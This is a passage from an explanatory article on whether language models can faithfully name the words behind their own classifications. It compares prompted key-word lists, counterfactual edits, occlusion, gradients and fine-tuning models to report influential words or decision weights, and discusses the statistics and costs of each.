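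These gains are small for samples of 100 texts. With GPT-4o on SST2 and two words, the rate rose from 77% to 82% with the parallel procedure and 84% with the sequential one. If we treat the samples as independent, each difference has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so either could be due to chance.

The methods ran on the same 100 sentences, so the standard error for paired results is more suitable, but Tan and colleagues don't report how many labels flipped under only one method. If seven sentences flipped only with the sequential procedure and none only with direct prompting, the standard error is √(7 − 49/100)/100, or 2.6 points, and the 7-point gain is probably real. If eleven flipped only with the sequential procedure and four only with direct prompting, the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

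The parallel procedure never lost in the 16 comparisons, which is more persuasive than any single gain, but the comparisons reuse the same reviews for several values of k and for both models. A difference in the prompts could also produce a consistent advantage. On all three datasets, only the parallel prompt tells the model to leave out stop words. If direct prompting sometimes uses one of its two places for "the", part of the parallel procedure's gain may come from this instruction, which anyone could add to the direct prompt. The instruction can't explain the sequential procedure's gains on the film reviews.

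The test itself may also favour counterfactuals. Suppose the model changed "dull" to "gripping" and the label flipped. If it then lists "dull", it can pass the test by making the same replacement again. The score may therefore rise because the model lists words it can replace to flip the label, even if other words influenced the original label more. Deleting the listed words and classifying the remaining text would avoid this, but Tan and colleagues didn't try that or include a random-word control.

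At the prices given earlier, the parallel procedure costs about $5 for 10,000 short sentences and $31 for 10,000 full reviews, compared with $1 and $4 for direct prompting. A program can replace the fourth call by comparing the two versions and listing the words that changed. This list doesn't depend on the model's self-report, but it misses edits that only insert a word.

### Using the counterfactual as the explanation

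A user can also skip the list and keep the edited text as the explanation. The main advantage is that the user can check it with one more call to the model. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar ran this check on seven open models and six datasets in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025). They called an edit valid if the model gave the edited text the intended label. In a second version, the model first named the words behind its label and then had to change only those.

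The table shows their results for film-review sentences. The model classified each edit in a new session. Edit size is the edit distance as a percentage of the longer text's length, averaged over the valid edits.

| Model | Valid, free edit | Size | Valid, named words only | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 80% | 24% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 42% | 83% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 76% | 95% | 71% |
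| Mistral Small 24B | 98% | 48% | 83% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 59% | 73% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% | 72% | 86% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 92% | 49% | 76% | 47% |

Most models could reverse their own label on most sentences. Results varied more on harder tasks, with validity ranging from 23% to 91% for pairs of sentences with three possible labels. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce valid edits more often, but in their table of free edits, the larger model in each family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons. The table agrees with the later finding that larger models reverse their own labels more often.

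But the free edits were large. Even Llama 3.3 70B, which made the smallest ones, had an average edit distance of 42%. If a model turns "dull, predictable" into "engaging, enjoyable" and rewrites the rest of the sentence as praise, the label will almost certainly change, but the user doesn't learn which word mattered. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between validity and minimality. It also found that models don't predict their own response while writing the edit unless told to, and that telling them to did not significantly improve the results.

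Limiting the edits to the words a model named tests its key-word list indirectly. If the list contained everything that decided the label, changing only those words should reverse the label. Validity fell for six of the seven models. But the edits were also smaller in most cases, so a model may have named the right words and changed too few of them. Llama 3.3 70B changed more of the text than before, which suggests it named long passages or ignored the restriction.

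*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested the same restriction on ten models and two tasks. Compared with a plain request for an edit, naming the words first raised the success rate in 11 of 20 cases and lowered it in nine. For the three largest Qwen 2.5 models, it lowered the rate on both tasks, for example from 94% to 83% for the 72B model on film reviews. Yet in 15 of the 20 cases, the edits made after naming words overlapped best with the words people had marked. Asking for key words first can therefore make an edit look more sensible without making it more likely to succeed.

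The check needs a new session, because earlier instructions left in the context may change the model's answer. When the conversation stayed in context, the validity of the DeepSeek model's edits on film sentences fell from 92% to 54%. On maths problems, the model had to revise a question so that its answer became a given number. Validity for Mistral Small rose from 0% to 86% on this task, probably because the model took the target number from the conversation.

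A program can also shrink a large edit that reverses the label. It restores the original words one at a time, classifies the text after each restoration, and keeps the restoration if the new label stays. If the model changed eight words, this takes eight more calls. The words still changed at the end are enough to reverse the label and can serve as a short list. Restoring the words in a different order may leave a different set, so the list may not be the only sufficient one, and it doesn't rank every influence on the label.

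### Training the model on measured answers

With access to the weights, a developer can measure which words matter and train the model to name them. Doi and colleagues did this with two sizes of Tulu-2. For each text, they took the word with the largest occlusion effect as the correct answer. They then built a conversation containing the text, the model's own label, a request for the single most important word, and that answer. They trained the model on 50,000 such conversations, adjusting the weights only to make the answer more probable, and mixed in 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's original training to preserve its other skills.

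The table shows how often the model changed its label when the word it had named was redacted, on about 5,000 new texts per dataset. The datasets are tweets labelled by sentiment (Sentiment140), sentence pairs (SNLI) and news titles sorted into four topics (AGNews). The right-hand columns give the accuracy of the labels.

| Model and texts | Labels changed, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
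|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tweets | 12.0% | 30.0% | 73.7% | 80.4% |
| 7B, sentence pairs | 19.9% | 45.7% | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| 7B, news titles | 24.8% | 19.9% | 75.0% | 53.2% |
| 13B, tweets | 14.0% | 25.5% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| 13B, sentence pairs | 17.7% | 29.9% | 81.4% | 65.3% |
| 13B, news titles | 18.5% | 28.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% |

The gain on tweets is larger than it looks, because even the best single word changed only 34% of the smaller model's labels. Training the models on correct labels instead of explanations had little effect on tweets (12.6% for the smaller model), so practice at the task doesn't explain the gain.

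On news titles, the 7B model got worse at naming the words, falling from 24.8% to 19.9%. That drop is more than five standard errors, so it isn't chance. Classification accuracy on news titles also fell by more than 20 points for both models, although Doi and colleagues write that it did not fall significantly. A changed classifier may no longer depend on the words that occlusion identified in the original, which could explain the 7B model's drop. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 13B model lost just as much accuracy and still got better at naming words. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to explain themselves can track changes in their behaviour even when the training answers stay fixed. If so, outdated answers may do less damage than expected.

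Training can also make labels easier to change, which would raise the score no matter which word the model named. Masking random words before and after training would reveal this, but Doi and colleagues don't report this control.

Training also helped when the models could list any number of words. Redacting the listed words then changed the labels of 45.1% of tweets for the smaller model, up from 21.6%, and 43.5% for the larger one, up from 23.4%. The trained models also did better when Doi and colleagues compared lists of the same length, from one word to five, so longer lists don't account for the whole gain. Training the larger model on tweets raised its score by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news titles, although the training included no explanations for either task.

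Doi and colleagues also asked for other forms of explanation, such as copying the text with the most important word redacted or editing it to reverse the label. Models that had learned only to name words generally did better at these too. But when asked to redact tweets, the larger model followed the required format in only 175 of 5,000 replies. The evidence for transfer between forms is therefore much weaker than the evidence for longer lists.

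### Self-report or a better guess

The training may have taught Tulu-2 to report what drove its own labels, or only which kinds of words usually drive labels. After training on tweets, the most common words in the larger model's successful answers included "not", "no", "hate" and "love". For news titles, they included "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks". Doi and colleagues take this change as a sign that the model didn't rely on fixed heuristics, but a model that had become better at guessing would show the same change, because anyone asked why a title is about business might name "Stocks".

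A better test is to train another model on the same answers. If it learns to name Tulu-2's influential words as well as Tulu-2 does, the training has taught a general skill. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* made this comparison with hints in multiple-choice questions. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to each question and recorded whether removing it changed Qwen3-8B's answer. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and a Llama model to predict whether the answer would change and what it would become.

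After training, the Qwen copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama, an outsider with the same training. Without training, Qwen got both right 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed.

The copy could have had this advantage without any record of how the hint influenced the answer. It can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by working out its own answer, while Llama has to guess what Qwen would choose. Being similar to the model being explained may also matter more than being the same model. In another experiment in the same study, models described what kinds of text activated features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 and its close relative Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, a difference within the margin of error, while Qwen3-8B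 scored 70.3.

The researchers in this study trained a copy of the model to explain and left the original unchanged, which is a practical advantage over the Tulu-2 training. A developer who did the same for key words would lose no classification accuracy. The lists would come from the copy rather than the classifier itself, but that matters little if they are right.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, followed their experiment with random decision weights by training the models to report them. They gave 100 invented decision-makers random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo and might care about its ceiling height. Each decision-maker chose the option with the higher total

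score = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ω₅x₅

where x is the value of an attribute and ω its weight. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 of these choices, without ever showing them the weights. They then estimated from new choices which weights the models were really using, and asked the models for the weights in separate sessions.

| Weights that the model reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
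|---|---|---|
| Instilled weights, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The numbers are correlations between the reported weights and those the models used. Models that had never learned the choices scored 0.10 and −0.01 on the instilled weights, so common sense doesn't explain those results. The researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The best correlation they cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

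The lower half of the table is closer to an ordinary user's situation, because nobody had instilled those weights. But those results are also easier to explain without introspection. If GPT-4o uses common sense to choose cereals for Jean Valjean, it can also use common sense to describe the weights, and training may only have taught it to express them better as numbers. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether another model could have reported the same weights, and they leave open whether the models introspect at all.

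*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses the same kind of choices, but separately measures how well the model follows the intended weights and how well its report matches the weights it actually uses. Separating the two would also help with key words, because a model can learn to give the intended answer after its behaviour has changed. But a model that accurately reports its general weights may still be unable to identify the words behind a particular label.

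### When to measure instead

Before a model can be trained to name influential words, someone has to measure each word's influence. The tweets in Doi and colleagues' study averaged 13 words, so occlusion on 50,000 of them took about 700,000 classifications. For a batch smaller than the training set, running occlusion on the batch itself makes more sense than training. Training is worthwhile when the same classifier will process far more texts than the training set contains, or when its users need an explanation immediately.

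If the weights are open, gradients are the natural alternative, because one forward and one backward pass score every token. They were more faithful than prompted lists in most of the earlier comparisons, but different gradient methods can give very different results. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* compared several methods on short biographies that Llama 3.1 8B had written from lists of facts. Input×Gradient's top-ranked fact was among the top two under occlusion only 25% of the time. A user should therefore compare a gradient method with occlusion on a sample of texts, or test it on a planted cue, before relying on it.

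For a black-box model, occlusion is affordable on short texts. On long reviews, a program can remove whole sentences first, then test single words only in the sentences that mattered. A 213-word review with 12 sentences needs 13 calls for the sentences and about 36 for the words in the top two sentences, so about 49 calls instead of 214. At the earlier prices, this reduces the cost for 10,000 reviews from $747 to about $171. The program may overlook two sentences that make the same complaint, though.

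The sentence-level study also proposes a way to explain a new text without calling the original model. A small network learns to tell matching pairs of prompts and replies from mismatched ones, using many examples collected from the black-box model. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit a given part of the reply. The system has about 181 million parameters, so it takes little compute to run. But it learns which sentences go with which replies and doesn't measure how a particular reply changes when a sentence is removed. It was also designed for replies made of full sentences, and a one-word label such as "negative" gives it much less to match.

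A key-word list can reduce the number of model calls needed for measurement by limiting which words are tested. The program prompts the model for ten words, masks each in turn, and keeps those with the largest effects. This takes about 12 calls for a review of any length, including the request for the list and a classification of the unedited text. Masking removes words the model named wrongly, but it can't recover an influential word the model left out. Repeating the request at a higher temperature, or adding the words that changed in a counterfactual, gives the program more candidates to test.
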